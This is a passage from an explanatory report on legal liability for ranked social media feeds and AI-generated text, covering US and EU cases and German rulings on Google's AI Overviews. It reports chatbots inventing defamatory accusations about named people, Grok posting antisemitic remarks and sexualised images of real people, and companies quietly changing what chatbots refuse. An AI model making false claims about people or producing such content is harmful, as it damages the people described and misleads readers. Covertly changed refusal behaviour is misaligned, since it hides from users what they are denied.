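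She nevertheless agreed with the three dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately accused the companies of designing addictive products. New York's older cases apply Section 230 to "traditional editorial functions", but she doubted that this phrase helps much in deciding cases about modern social media platforms. The dissenters would have let the case go forward, noting that Gendron had called himself an online "addict" in his diary. The companies won, but four of the seven judges doubted that Section 230 blocks every claim of this kind.

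The decision is a weak guide to future cases. Goldman points out that the majority opinion has only six paragraphs and no named author. A footnote limits the ruling to situations where the platforms allegedly harmed the shooter, who then harmed the plaintiffs. The decision also upheld the dismissal of claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan under Section 230, because the plaintiffs had never said which of those services' features were addictive.

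A plaintiff whose design claim gets past both legal protections still has to prove that the design caused her injury, and this is now the main obstacle. If she blames the posts she saw, the company can invoke Section 230. She therefore has to explain how scrolling alone could have caused her particular injury, when her family, her school and other apps may also have affected her.

The woman in Los Angeles managed this, persuading the jury after a month of evidence, but she was suing over harm to herself. The Buffalo families had to show how an app's design led a stranger to commit murder. An audit that reruns a feed without one of its sources can show whether that source put a post on someone's screen, but not how the post affected the reader.

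### Waiting for the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court has turned down several chances to resolve these questions. According to the ABA Journal, it refused to hear a suit in which the daughter of Clementa Pinckney, one of nine people murdered at a church in Charleston, said that Facebook had radicalised the killer. In May 2026 it also left in place a Vermont ruling that let the state sue Meta (Whitehurst, 2026, *Supreme Court rejects Meta's appeal in Vermont social media addiction case*). That appeal was about whether Vermont's courts had jurisdiction over Meta. A refusal to hear a case doesn't mean that the justices agree with the result.

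In its petition in the Nevada case, filed on 7 August, Meta asks whether Section 230 blocks claims over *how* a platform publishes other people's posts and, if it doesn't, whether the First Amendment does. The Court does not appear to have decided yet whether it will take the case.

Courts disagree over Section 230, but the split is less clear than Meta's count of eight courts on its side and four against suggests. The eight include the New York court that ruled on Buffalo, but the state's highest court has since decided the claims against Meta on other grounds. The four include the Fourth Circuit, which nevertheless threw out the Charleston suit under Section 230 because the suit blamed Facebook for the content of the posts.

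Some judges are also unhappy with Section 230. In a 2026 case about violence in Myanmar, a Ninth Circuit panel rejected the argument that Myanmar's law, which has no equivalent of Section 230, should govern the claims. But it raised Section 230 on its own initiative and criticised how courts had applied it, according to the hostile commentary *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*. Congress could end the uncertainty by passing one of the proposals to amend or repeal the law, but so far the courts have done more than Congress to change how it applies.

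### The doctor and the woman with the video

In most of the country, the doctor in Case B would probably lose against the platform. The accusation did damage because it was false, and the falsehood came from the user who posted it. Even the courts with the narrowest view of Section 230 usually apply it to such a claim. Under the test from the Fourth Circuit and Massachusetts, the claim concerns publishing, and the doctor would be holding the platform responsible for what the post contained. The Knight Institute's compromise wouldn't help the doctor if the platform only amplified the accusation.

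Since a 1997 case against America Online, courts have generally held that Section 230 protects a service even after someone tells it that a post is defamatory. A bookshop that kept selling a libellous book after such a warning would be at greater risk of liability.

The doctor would have a better chance in Pennsylvania, where a federal judge would have to follow *Anderson*. The recommendation might count as the platform's own speech there, although the Third Circuit might not extend its reasoning from a dangerous challenge to a libel. The doctor would then have to prove an ordinary libel case, including that the company had at least been careless, which is difficult if no employee ever saw the post.

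The doctor's other option is a design claim. The doctor could argue that a ranking system that rewards arguments will predictably spread false accusations, and that the company could have lowered the weight on replies without monitoring anyone's posts. Causation would be easier to prove than in the Buffalo case, because a lie read by two million people can be expected to damage a reputation, and no gunman intervened. The doctor would still have to separate the damage done by the extra readers the platform brought from the damage the author would have done alone. A court might also decide that the suit was really about the author's false statement rather than the platform's design.

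The woman in Case A has almost no claim against the platform, even though the classifier was wrong. Removing a post is a publishing decision that Section 230 protects, and in *Moody* the Supreme Court treated moderation as an exercise of the platform's own First Amendment rights. In June 2025 the Court refused to hear an appeal by a man who said Facebook had destroyed his pages and his income from them by removing posts, according to Mealey's *High Court Won't Review 9th Circuit Affirmance Of Dismissal Of Suit* (2025).

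A state could try to help her by requiring platforms to carry lawful posts, as Florida did for some political content. According to a June 2026 post on Techdirt's *ccia* page, the judge now handling the challenge to Florida's law has again written that the First Amendment protects moderation, but the case must still go to trial.

She might have a stronger claim if the platform had broken a promise. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit let users sue Meta over a commitment in its terms to act against scam advertisements, because the duty came from the promise and not from Meta's role as a publisher. A platform that guaranteed human review of every appeal, and then let software reject hers, could face a similar claim. But platforms write their own terms, and after that ruling their lawyers will advise them to promise less.

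## When is a platform liable in the European Union for what its algorithm ranks?

If the doctor in Case B practised in Frankfurt, the platform would have to rely on the EU's hosting exemption instead of Section 230. The exemption has stricter conditions and covers only services that are neutral towards what they store.

Social media companies have long argued that they are neutral because they only provide the technology that users publish on. In June 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, held that a company can lose its exemption from liability because of how its algorithm orders users' content. Three months later, a German court applied that ruling to Meta.

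### Four questions for a judge

The hosting exemption began as Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 and is now Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026), legislators wanted to stop national laws from forcing online services to vet everything users uploaded. The directive came three years before MySpace, the first major social network.

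When someone sues a platform over a user's post, the judge has to answer up to four questions:

1. Would another law, such as a national law on defamation or trade marks, make the platform liable? If not, it needs no exemption.
2. Is the platform neutral? Its role must be technical, automatic and passive, so that it has neither knowledge of the content nor control over it.
3. Did the platform know about this illegal post? If the claimant wants damages, it is enough that the platform knew facts that made the illegality apparent.
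4. If it knew, did it quickly remove the post or block access to it?

A neutral platform owes no damages for an illegal post if it didn't know about the post, or if it acted quickly once it found out. A court can still order the platform to remove it.

The exemption is only a defence. A platform that loses it can still argue, like any other defendant, that the post was legal, that the platform was not at fault or that it didn't cause the harm, as the law firm Matheson points out in *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*. The person who wrote the post may also be liable.

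A second rule, now Article 8 of the DSA, forbids governments and courts from making a host monitor everything it stores, but they can make it look for specific content. In 2019 the CJEU allowed courts to order a host to remove copies of a post that a court had found illegal, because software can find the copies without assessing each one again.

*The Algorithm, Singular* (Hof, 2026) gives an example very close to Case B. A user with a false name accuses someone of running a scam, and a recommender shows the accusation to a hundred thousand people instead of forty. Under the law as people understood it for 25 years, the victim could get the post taken down, but could not get damages from the platform for the hundred thousand views or an order to scan every new post for similar lies.

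In 2011 the CJEU held that an online marketplace is not neutral towards advertisements that it promotes or helps a seller to present better, and so loses its exemption from liability for them. But in 2021 the court held that YouTube could qualify for the exemption even though it recommended videos based on users' profiles and preferences.

### Russmedia and the duty to check first

The first of three recent rulings concerned an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace, not ranking. An unidentified user posted the advertisement, which falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photograph and telephone number. Russmedia, which owned the marketplace, removed the advertisement within an hour of being told about it, but other sites had already copied it.

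Russmedia had acted quickly, as the hosting exemption requires. But in December 2025 the CJEU held that the exemption doesn't affect duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. According to the CJEU's press release *Data protection* (2025), a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive personal data before it publishes them. It must then check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is true, it must refuse the advertisement unless another GDPR exception applies, as PwC's *ECJ* adds. Russmedia could still use the hosting exemption against claims that don't involve data protection.

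The law professor Lorna Woods (2025) reports that some commentators think the ruling reshapes the duties of every online service, while others doubt that it applies far beyond the facts of the case. A marketplace might manage to check its advertisers' identities, but a social network would have to do something similar for every post that reveals sensitive facts about someone, including posts by people who have good reason to stay anonymous. The law firm Loschelder (2026) expects the ruling to influence a case in Germany's Federal Court of Justice, in which the politician Renate Künast is suing Meta over a false quotation.

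The doctor in Case B could try a claim under the GDPR, because an accusation against a named person contains personal data. But the duty to check before publication in Russmedia concerned sensitive data, which includes data about people's health and sex lives, and an accusation about someone's work doesn't clearly qualify. The ruling also doesn't help with the doctor's main complaint, that the platform showed the post to two million people.

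### A driving app and the control test

The most important ruling for recommender systems came from a dispute over Coyote, a French app that warns drivers about roadside checks reported by other drivers. French law lets the authorities temporarily ban such apps, within a limited area, from passing on messages that would reveal alcohol and drug tests or certain police operations. Coyote System, the app's maker, objected that this would force it to monitor everything its users sent.

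France's highest administrative court referred the dispute to the CJEU along with a challenge by two Czech companies that run pornographic websites. France wanted them to verify visitors' ages. The CJEU decided both cases on 16 June 2026. In the Czech companies' case, it held that a country can't use a general law to impose such a duty on all sites based elsewhere in the EU. The country can issue orders to individual sites, usually after asking their home country to act.

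In Coyote's case, the CJEU first considered whether the company was a host, because only hosts can rely on the ban on general monitoring. A host must neither know about the content nor control it. The CJEU treated these as separate conditions, so a company that controls content loses the exemption even if it does not know what the content is.

The CJEU held that a company has control if its algorithm determines "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" people see users' content. The algorithm must do this in the interest of the company or its service, and must do more than sort and index content to make it easier to find. No employee needs to promote, change or delete a particular message, because the company exercised its control when it set up the algorithm.

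This makes it much harder for a company to defend itself by saying that no employee saw a post. It also avoids a problem in the philosophical argument about responsibility, which is whether people could have predicted a particular outcome. Nobody at a platform needs to have foreseen the accusation against the doctor, because the judge looks at the rules the company chose for every post.

A company that fails the control test also loses the protection of the ban on general monitoring, according to ACA-Europe's *Monthly case law digest* (2026). But the CJEU thought France could probably restrict Coyote even if the company was a host, because software could block messages about a particular place and time without anyone having to read them.

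The CJEU never decided whether Coyote had control. The app's algorithm combined users' reports, discarded those that other users hadn't confirmed and produced new traffic alerts, according to the law firm De Bandt. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the CJEU on the case, thought this created a new body of information. A social media feed usually shows a post as its author wrote it, so a platform could argue that Coyote did more to its users' content than a feed does. But the CJEU's test depends on how a service distributes content and doesn't require the service to create anything new. The CJEU's press release, *Information society services* (2026), describes the test without limiting it to driving apps.

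### Checking a channel before paying it

A month later, the CJEU held that YouTube can lose the exemption because of what it knows. Italy bans nearly all gambling advertising. In 2022 its communications regulator, AGCOM, fined Google €750,000 over five YouTube channels that promoted gambling sites, and ordered it to remove 630 videos. The channels offered to pay viewers of any age for videos of their winnings.

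Google had a partnership agreement with the videos' creator and shared advertising revenue with them. Before making such an agreement, Google examines the channel's main theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and information such as their titles. The CJEU held that this review gave Google "specific knowledge of the essential content" of the channel, even though Google didn't watch every video. The Italian court still has to confirm the facts, but the CJEU thought Google could not reasonably have missed that the channels were about gambling.

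Under the judgment, which kanzlei.biz reprinted in *EuGH* (2026), a platform does not lose its exemption merely because it learns about an illegal video by chance or from a report, or because it scans uploads for illegal content. If a report were enough to end a platform's neutrality, no platform could benefit from the part of the law that protects platforms that remove illegal content after learning about it.

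Small differences between scans can affect whether a platform is liable. The CJEU held that Google's examination of videos gave it knowledge, whether people or software carried it out. Unlike the usual scan of every upload, this examination was meant to decide whom Google would pay, and it also covered the videos' originality and quality. X's filters for posts that Grok has labelled as gore or spam look safe under this ruling. The ruling's effect is less clear if a platform uses similar labels to decide which posts to promote.

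Google had called AGCOM's decision censorship. AGCOM commissioner Massimiliano Capitanio said that a company which selects, monitors and makes money from videos has "editorial responsibility", according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The term fairly describes choosing business partners after examining their work. It fits a recommender less well, because an editor usually reads an article before placing it.

### Finanzfluss against Meta

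The first big test for social media came in Germany and involved Finanzfluss, a financial education company with more than 600,000 Instagram followers. Unknown people used its logo, and the name and face of its co-founder Thomas Kehl, in fake profiles and paid advertisements for fraudulent investments. Anyone who clicked ended up in a closed WhatsApp group that promoted the investments.

According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Alman mahkemesi, Meta’yı platformlarındaki "dolandırıcılık amaçlı reklamlar"dan sorumlu tuttu* (2026), Finanzfluss reported about 260 cases to Meta in August 2024 alone and said that removal took up to 62 days. It also told Meta how to recognise the fakes. Baneke and colleagues recount that new ones kept appearing almost daily, and that Finanzfluss had to assign a full-time employee to find and report them.

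Finanzfluss and Kehl sued under German law, and in September 2026 the Frankfurt Regional Court ordered Meta to stop the advertisements, disclose what it had earned from them and pay damages. The court found that the advertisements violated rights that protect the identity and reputation of people and companies, according to Nicolas's *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Facebook und Instagram* (2026). Meta had argued that it was a neutral host, but the court applied the control test from Coyote and denied Meta the exemption. ZDFheute's *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Instagram und Facebook* (2026) reported that the judgment was not yet final and that Meta was considering legal action.

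Meta might have lost part of this case under the old rules, because leaving an advertisement up for 62 days after someone reports it is not acting quickly. The control test matters more for the fakes that nobody had reported, because a neutral host would not have been liable for them.

The case also involved paid advertisements, which gives it a firmer basis than a suit over an ordinary post would have, because Meta sells the space, runs the auction and chooses the audience. But some of the fakes were ordinary profiles and posts.

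According to the digital rights advocate Jan Penfrat (2026), the Frankfurt judges contrasted Meta's services with Mastodon and Bluesky to explain why platforms with chronological feeds have better protection. Mastodon is a network of independently run servers that normally show the newest posts first. Bluesky also offers a chronological feed, but users can switch to ranked feeds, including some made by other users. Hof argues that the CJEU had a very specific kind of platform in mind, which makes its test hard to apply to open networks like these. If a Bluesky user chooses a feed that a stranger designed, it isn't clear whether Bluesky, the stranger or the user determines what appears in it.

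### Does every ranked feed lose its protection?

Most of the old law still applies under the narrow reading of Coyote. Matheson argues that the CJEU did not overturn its 2021 ruling on YouTube, and even cited it. On this reading, a platform can still recommend videos that match a user's preferences, and it loses the exemption only if its algorithm also sets priorities in the company's own interest.

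On the broad reading, nearly every platform with a ranked feed loses the hosting defence. Conventus Law's *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* concludes that the CJEU has "largely swept away" this defence for platforms that rank content by algorithm.

| How a service shows users' posts | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first, from accounts the user follows | exempt | exempt |
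| Search results that match the user's words | exempt | unclear |
| Recommendations that match the user's interests | usually exempt | not exempt |
| A feed that ranks posts to keep people on the app | probably not exempt | not exempt |

In its 2021 ruling, the CJEU held that recommending videos to users didn't prove that YouTube had specific knowledge of illegal ones. In Coyote, it held that control counts separately from knowledge. The court could therefore find that recommending videos gives a company control without contradicting the 2021 ruling, and this weakens the best precedent for the narrow reading.

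The narrow reading also relies on the phrase about the company's own interest. But the full phrase is "in the interest of the operator or its service", and almost any useful ranking benefits the service. A feed that shows people what they like keeps them coming back, which benefits both them and the company. Judges would need a way to separate the two interests, and the CJEU didn't provide one. It also didn't explain how much sorting counts as mere indexing. The law firm Potter Clarkson, in *CJEU rules on hosting defence for EU platforms*, notes that courts will have to interpret this.

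The DSA provides a better argument for the narrow reading. It defines an online platform as a type of hosting service, then sets rules for the recommender systems that online platforms use. EU lawmakers evidently believed that a service could rank posts and still be a host. If ranking alone disqualified a service from being a host, the largest social networks might fall outside the rules that the EU wrote for them. The CJEU didn't have to deal with this problem because it was interpreting the older directive, but it may have to when a case under the DSA arrives.

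The broad reading is also hard to reconcile with moderation, since a spam filter also determines the conditions under which people see a post. Hof points out that control can't mean any influence over what people see, because moderation would then count. Under Article 7 of the DSA, often called its Good Samaritan clause, a service doesn't lose the exemption *solely* because it looks for illegal content and removes it in good faith.

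The CJEU's wording supports the broad reading for feeds that maximise attention, but the structure of the DSA supports some limit on that reading. X's published weights show where the limit might be. Listing posts by topic is easy to describe as indexing, but giving a likely reply far more weight than a likely like is hard to describe that way. Judges will find the many systems in between harder to classify, and will first need to know how each one works.

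### Three objections

Johnson (2026), in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, defends the companies. She works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. She objects that platforms don't review every item they rank, so it is unrealistic to treat ranking as evidence that they know what an item contains. She would hold the fraudsters responsible and worries that platforms will give up targeted advertising, which small businesses depend on.

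Finanzfluss's claims came from German law, and the DSA only offered Meta a defence, so Johnson is wrong to describe Meta as liable under the DSA. The CJEU also held that control is enough without knowledge, rather than treating ranking as evidence of knowledge. Johnson's practical point still holds, because a company liable for posts it has never seen must either check them all or accept the risk.

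Her argument about the fraudsters is weaker. Nobody had identified them, but Meta was selling them advertising space and had received hundreds of reports. Holding Meta liable gives it a reason to reconsider its 95% threshold for banning suspected fraudsters, and the police can still look for the people behind the advertisements.

In *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, FitzGerald (2026) criticises how the CJEU reached its Coyote ruling. He writes that the ruling, taken on its face, "eviscerates" the EU's equivalent of Section 230, and that the judges owe Europe an explanation. In support of their ruling, the judges can point to the introduction to the e-Commerce Directive, which limits the liability exemptions to services with "neither knowledge of nor control over" the information, an idea the DSA repeats.

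But the same passage in the directive describes services that give access to a communication network and store information briefly to speed up its transmission. That is a poor description of Facebook, or of any website that keeps people's posts for years. If judges took the whole passage literally, hardly any host would qualify. The CJEU relied on the passage long before Coyote, so the neutrality requirement was not new. But in Coyote, a case about traffic warnings, the court made far more depend on the word "control", and FitzGerald reasonably argues that a change of this size needed more explanation.

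The digital rights group EFF warns of collateral damage to freedom of expression in *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (Schmon, 2026). A platform that might have to pay for an unlawful post, and can't tell which posts are unlawful, will be tempted to remove or hide anything doubtful. Defenders of the ruling can answer that a company may also reduce its risk by promoting fewer posts from strangers, which leaves those posts online.

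### Platforms that must adjust their ranking

The DSA also requires very large online platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the risks that their services create for society and reduce them, for example by changing their recommender systems. Baneke and colleagues see an inherent tension between these duties and the hosting exemption. To keep the exemption, a platform has to stay neutral towards its users' posts, but to meet its other duties it may have to decide that some posts should reach fewer people.

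Suppose a platform's own assessment finds that its feed spreads false medical claims, and the company responds by giving replies less weight in its ranking, as the DSA encourages. The doctor's lawyer could then use that decision as proof that the company controls the feed. A company that had never examined its ranking would have left less evidence of control.

The Good Samaritan clause partly solves this. It also covers measures that a service takes to comply with the law, including the DSA, so a platform doesn't lose the exemption solely because it made its feed safer. But the DSA doesn't require any company to rank posts by predicted replies, so a company that did so for its own benefit can't defend its original ranking as compliance with the law.

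Judges would therefore have to separate the ranking a company chose for itself from the changes it made to comply with its duties. That will be difficult in a system that combines dozens of predictions. If judges confused the two, they could punish companies for reducing risks, or let them avoid liability by calling every commercial decision a safety measure.

### The doctor in Frankfurt

The doctor in Case B would begin with German law, which lets people sue over false statements of fact that damage their reputation. The doctor would have to show that the accusation was a statement of fact, not an opinion. Finanzfluss had an easier task because it could show that the advertisements used its logo and Kehl's face without permission.

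The platform would then claim the hosting exemption, and the judge would consider how it ranks posts. On the broad reading, a feed that ranks posts by predicted reactions fails the control test. On the narrow reading, the platform could reply that it only shows people what interests them. The doctor would want to prove that the platform ranked arguments higher because they keep people on the app. The ranking weights X has published would help prove this, but a doctor suing a platform that keeps its weights secret might have to ask the judge to order it to disclose how its feed works.

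If the platform kept the exemption, the doctor would be in the same position as the victim in Hof's example. The platform would have to remove the accusation once it knew the post was illegal, and a court could order it to remove copies. But it would owe the doctor nothing for the two million people who had already read the accusation.

Even if the platform lost the exemption, the doctor would still have to establish its liability under German law. The judge would have to decide whether that law treats a company that recommends a statement like a newspaper that prints it, or holds the company liable only if it should have noticed the problem. The CJEU has left such questions to national law, so a court in Madrid might decide differently. As in the United States, the doctor would also have to distinguish the harm caused by the recommender from the harm caused by the author.

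The doctor might also ask for an order requiring the platform to search for new versions of the accusation. A platform that had lost the exemption could not object that this was general monitoring. It could still argue that such a broad search would violate its users' freedom of expression, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects whether or not the platform is a host.

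## Who answers for words that an AI system writes itself?

In Case B, a user wrote the lie about the doctor. Lawmakers wrote Section 230 and the EU's hosting exemption for that situation. Neither fits well when a company's own software writes the lie.

*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor in Germany who had been chief physician at a university hospital. In August 2026 a colleague warned him about the answers in AI Mode, a part of Google's search engine that writes its own text. When people searched for his name and the German word for being suspended from work, AI Mode answered that he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment cases. All of this concerned another former professor. The doctor explained the mistake to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would do nothing.

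No person had written the accusation, so he had no author to pursue. On 24 September, a court in Aachen ordered Google to stop making it.

### The publisher and the scam

The Aachen judges relied on a longer ruling from May 2026 by LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich. That case concerned Verlagshaus24, a publisher's online shop. When people typed the shop's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". Those who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, a summary that Google's software writes and displays above the usual links.

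One overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the shop trapped customers in subscriptions and changed its name to avoid being identified. The text also included advice not to pay unjustified demands. The software had confused the publisher with other companies. The overview's sources included a law firm's warning about those companies, but the warning didn't mention the publisher.

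The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google answered that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 24 February Google asked for more information. A search in the meantime had produced much the same accusations.

Under German law, a company that directly violates someone's rights can be ordered to stop even if it was not at fault. A company that only contributes to another person's violation has narrower duties. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applies these narrower duties to ordinary search results, so Google must act on a link only after a specific complaint reveals an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should cover its overviews because they only present information from other websites.

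The Munich judges disagreed and treated the overviews as Google's own statements. The software had generated a newly worded answer with its own headings and added advice. Some of its claims appeared on none of the linked pages. Google chose to offer this software, and only Google could influence how it worked.

The Federal Court of Justice had exempted search engines from a general duty to check because people can't use the internet without them, and because a search engine can't investigate every website it lists. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to Google's summaries, because people can find their way around the internet with links alone and Google can check a summary against its sources.

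Google also argued that readers could follow the links and knew they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The judges compared such readers to people who see only the front page of a newspaper. A publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that an overview would be little use if everyone had to check all its sources.

Their most important argument about the accountability gap is that the victim could be left with nobody who had to correct the falsehood. The publisher couldn't sue the websites in the links, because those sites had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could also ignore any falsehood that took some work to confirm.

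### How much of a summary belongs to Google?

The ruling is an interim injunction, so it orders Google to stop but awards no damages. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. By the time of the hearing, its overviews no longer showed the disputed text, and some included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious company. The judges still thought an order was necessary, because the answers vary and Google couldn't rule out that the accusations would return.

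Google told Reuters that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). It described the case as one about "specific and narrow errors" and said the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate. That may be true, but it doesn't help the publisher, because a newspaper that prints thousands of correct articles still has to answer for a libellous one.

A harder case is a summary that accurately repeats someone else's lie. Google had pointed to customer reviews that complained about the publisher's service. LG München I held that Google had made these complaints its own by using them to write new statements. Since the statements could seriously damage the publisher's business, Google had to show that they were probably true, and reviews by unknown users were not enough. If an AI Overview repeated the accusation in Case B, the doctor could likewise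 argue that the company must defend it as its own claim, even though a user had invented it.

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view of Google's AI Overview. *KI Flash* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm SKW Schwarz, compares the two decisions. A perfume company had complained that Google's summaries named its brands and recommended cheap imitations. The Berlin court held that Google was not using the trademarks in its own advertising. It found that readers would understand the text as a search aid and that each statement was supported by a link to a matching search result.

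The two rulings are compatible, because a trademark claim depends on whether a company used a sign to promote its own business, while a libel claim depends on whether it made a false statement. But the Berlin ruling makes it risky to generalise from the Munich one. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, concludes that companies must now answer for everything their generative systems tell the public. The German decisions support the narrower conclusion that a company is more likely to be liable the further its software goes beyond its sources, especially when the software adds judgements and advice.

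According to Vetrugno, a court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That court, Germany's highest for civil cases, may soon have to decide the question.

The Aachen case suggests that checking a complaint need not take much work. The judges wrote that Google would have found out that the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. This is plausible when a system has confused two people and the sources are online. It would work less well for the doctor in Case B, whose treatment of patients is confidential and so can't be checked online.

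### Fault and disclaimers in the United States

The usual remedy for libel in American law is damages, which depend on fault. A private person must show at least negligence, while a public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Both tests assume that somebody wrote or approved the statement. When a chatbot invents an accusation in a private conversation, no employee has seen it, so a plaintiff has to look for fault in how the company built, tested and sold the system.

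Mark Walters, a radio host who talks about gun rights, tried this in Georgia. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT wrote that Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The real lawsuit did not involve him. The journalist soon realised that the answer was false and never published it.

In May 2025 the court in *Walters v. OpenAI* ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three main reasons. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned that it could make mistakes and said it couldn't open the document. Walters had not shown negligence, let alone actual malice, because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and told users about them. And he had suffered no harm, because the only person who read the accusation didn't believe it.

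The disclaimer helped OpenAI because it made the answer less believable and was evidence that the company had been careful. In Munich, the overview carried no warning that it might be unreliable, and the judges didn't think the chance to check a claim excuses the company that makes it. The difference is partly due to the facts, since the journalist could compare the answer with the real lawsuit, while somebody who looks up an online shop has usually never heard of the other companies involved.

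A disclaimer should count for less when a company advertises the same product as a reliable source of answers. It also does little to protect the person an answer describes, who never agreed to it. If an AI system makes a false claim about a shop, a customer who has read "AI can make mistakes" may still buy from a different one.

Other plaintiffs have stronger facts than Walters. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview. The company says customers cancelled their contracts because the overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta the same year because its chatbot had linked him to the Capitol riot of January 2021. Meta settled within months, so no court decided whether it was at fault.

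Complaints could matter more in the United States than they do in Munich. A company can plausibly deny knowing about a false answer it has never heard of. But if the victim has sent proof and the company has refused to act, as Google did with the doctor in Aachen, a jury could find that the company knew the answer was false.

### Grok: one company for the model, the platform and the ranking

On most platforms, the company that shows a post did not write it. With Grok's posts on X, xAI does both, because it develops the model and bought X in March 2025. Grok answers users publicly from its own account, and X's recommender determines who sees those replies. Grok also labels other people's posts for X's filters. Every step behind a false statement by Grok, except the user's request, therefore traces back to the same company.

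In September 2025, a Hamburg court prohibited a claim, posted by Grok's account, that the German campaign group Campact lived on taxpayers' money. Vetrugno counts this ruling among those that led up to the Munich decision.

Other incidents had no single victim who could sue. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the model's standing instructions without permission, and the company started publishing those instructions. In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and blamed a software update, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

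These explanations were more specific than most platforms offer. But xAI investigated itself, decided what to publish and did not name the person behind the May change. In its July explanation, xAI also blamed old code, although it had told Grok only days earlier not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

Around the turn of 2026, users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and its account published sexualised images of women and, in some cases, children. X first limited the image tool to paying subscribers, and later said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The users are to blame for their requests, but the company built the tool, carried out the requests and published the results.

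On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation under the DSA into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before it introduced them in the EU. It also extended an older investigation of X's recommender system to cover the switch to ranking based on Grok. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that X broke the law, and the DSA sets no deadline for finishing one. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

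The DSA's risk rules suit this case better than its hosting exemption does. They apply to how a very large platform designs and runs its service, so the Commission doesn't have to decide whether a reply by Grok counts as a user's content or the company's.

### Can there be free speech without a speaker?

A company that answers for generated text as its own statement may also want to defend that text as its own free speech. LG München I accepted that Google could invoke freedom of expression for its overviews but gave this little weight. The court reasoned that an algorithm had produced the opinion that the publisher was dubious, that this opinion expressed nobody's conviction, and that the overviews were mainly a business activity.

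In *Speech without a Speaker*, Bassini (2025) asks whether AI-generated text deserves constitutional protection. One objection is that freedom of speech belongs to speakers, and generated text has no speaker. Treating the programmers as the speakers doesn't solve the problem, because the system draws its own inferences and produces sentences they didn't write or expect.

Bassini doubts that a text loses legal protection just because no human wrote it. The First Amendment forbids the government to restrict speech and doesn't list who may speak, and American courts have long applied it to corporations. The European Convention on Human Rights grants freedom of expression to "everyone", which sounds more like a right of human beings, but the European Court of Human Rights has extended it to media companies. The usual reasons for protecting speech are that it helps people find the truth, govern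 themselves and develop as individuals, and a generated text can sometimes help with each of these. Bassini gives most weight to a fourth reason, distrust of government, which is just as strong when the government censors text written by a machine.

The argument therefore shifts from the speaker to the listener. Suppose a government banned chatbots from explaining how to complain about the police. Everyone who wanted the explanation would lose access to it, even though no author's right to speak had been taken away. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann made a related point when he compared search engines to advisers. Bassini reports that Grimmelmann thought search results deserve protection because they are useful to readers, not because they express anything.

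Some scholars resist extending protection this far. Tim Wu would separate human expression from machine communication that only performs a function. His distinction works for a signal that opens a garage door, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot's essay on abortion law, which readers may use just as they would a newspaper article.

Listeners' interests are a good reason to limit what governments can ban, but they don't excuse false accusations. People who searched for the doctor in Aachen gained nothing from reading about another man's conviction. But listeners would lose something if fear of lawsuits made companies stop answering questions about named people and businesses. Somebody who types "scam" after a shop's name may be about to send it money, and fraudsters do run some shops.

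### When a chatbot declines to answer

A chatbot may refuse to answer all or part of a request. Companies produce these refusals by training the model to refuse or by adding a separate filter that blocks some text before it reaches the user. In both cases, people at the company have decided what the public may get from the system, as they do when they write the rules for removing posts.

Governments also have views about what chatbots should say. China requires generated text to reflect "core socialist values". In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that federal agencies would buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". A company may satisfy a government by changing what its chatbot refuses to answer, without telling users.

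In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system called AI Watchman to detect such changes. They began with 401 topics that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, studies, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese internet. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia texts on these 421 topics and translated them into Chinese.

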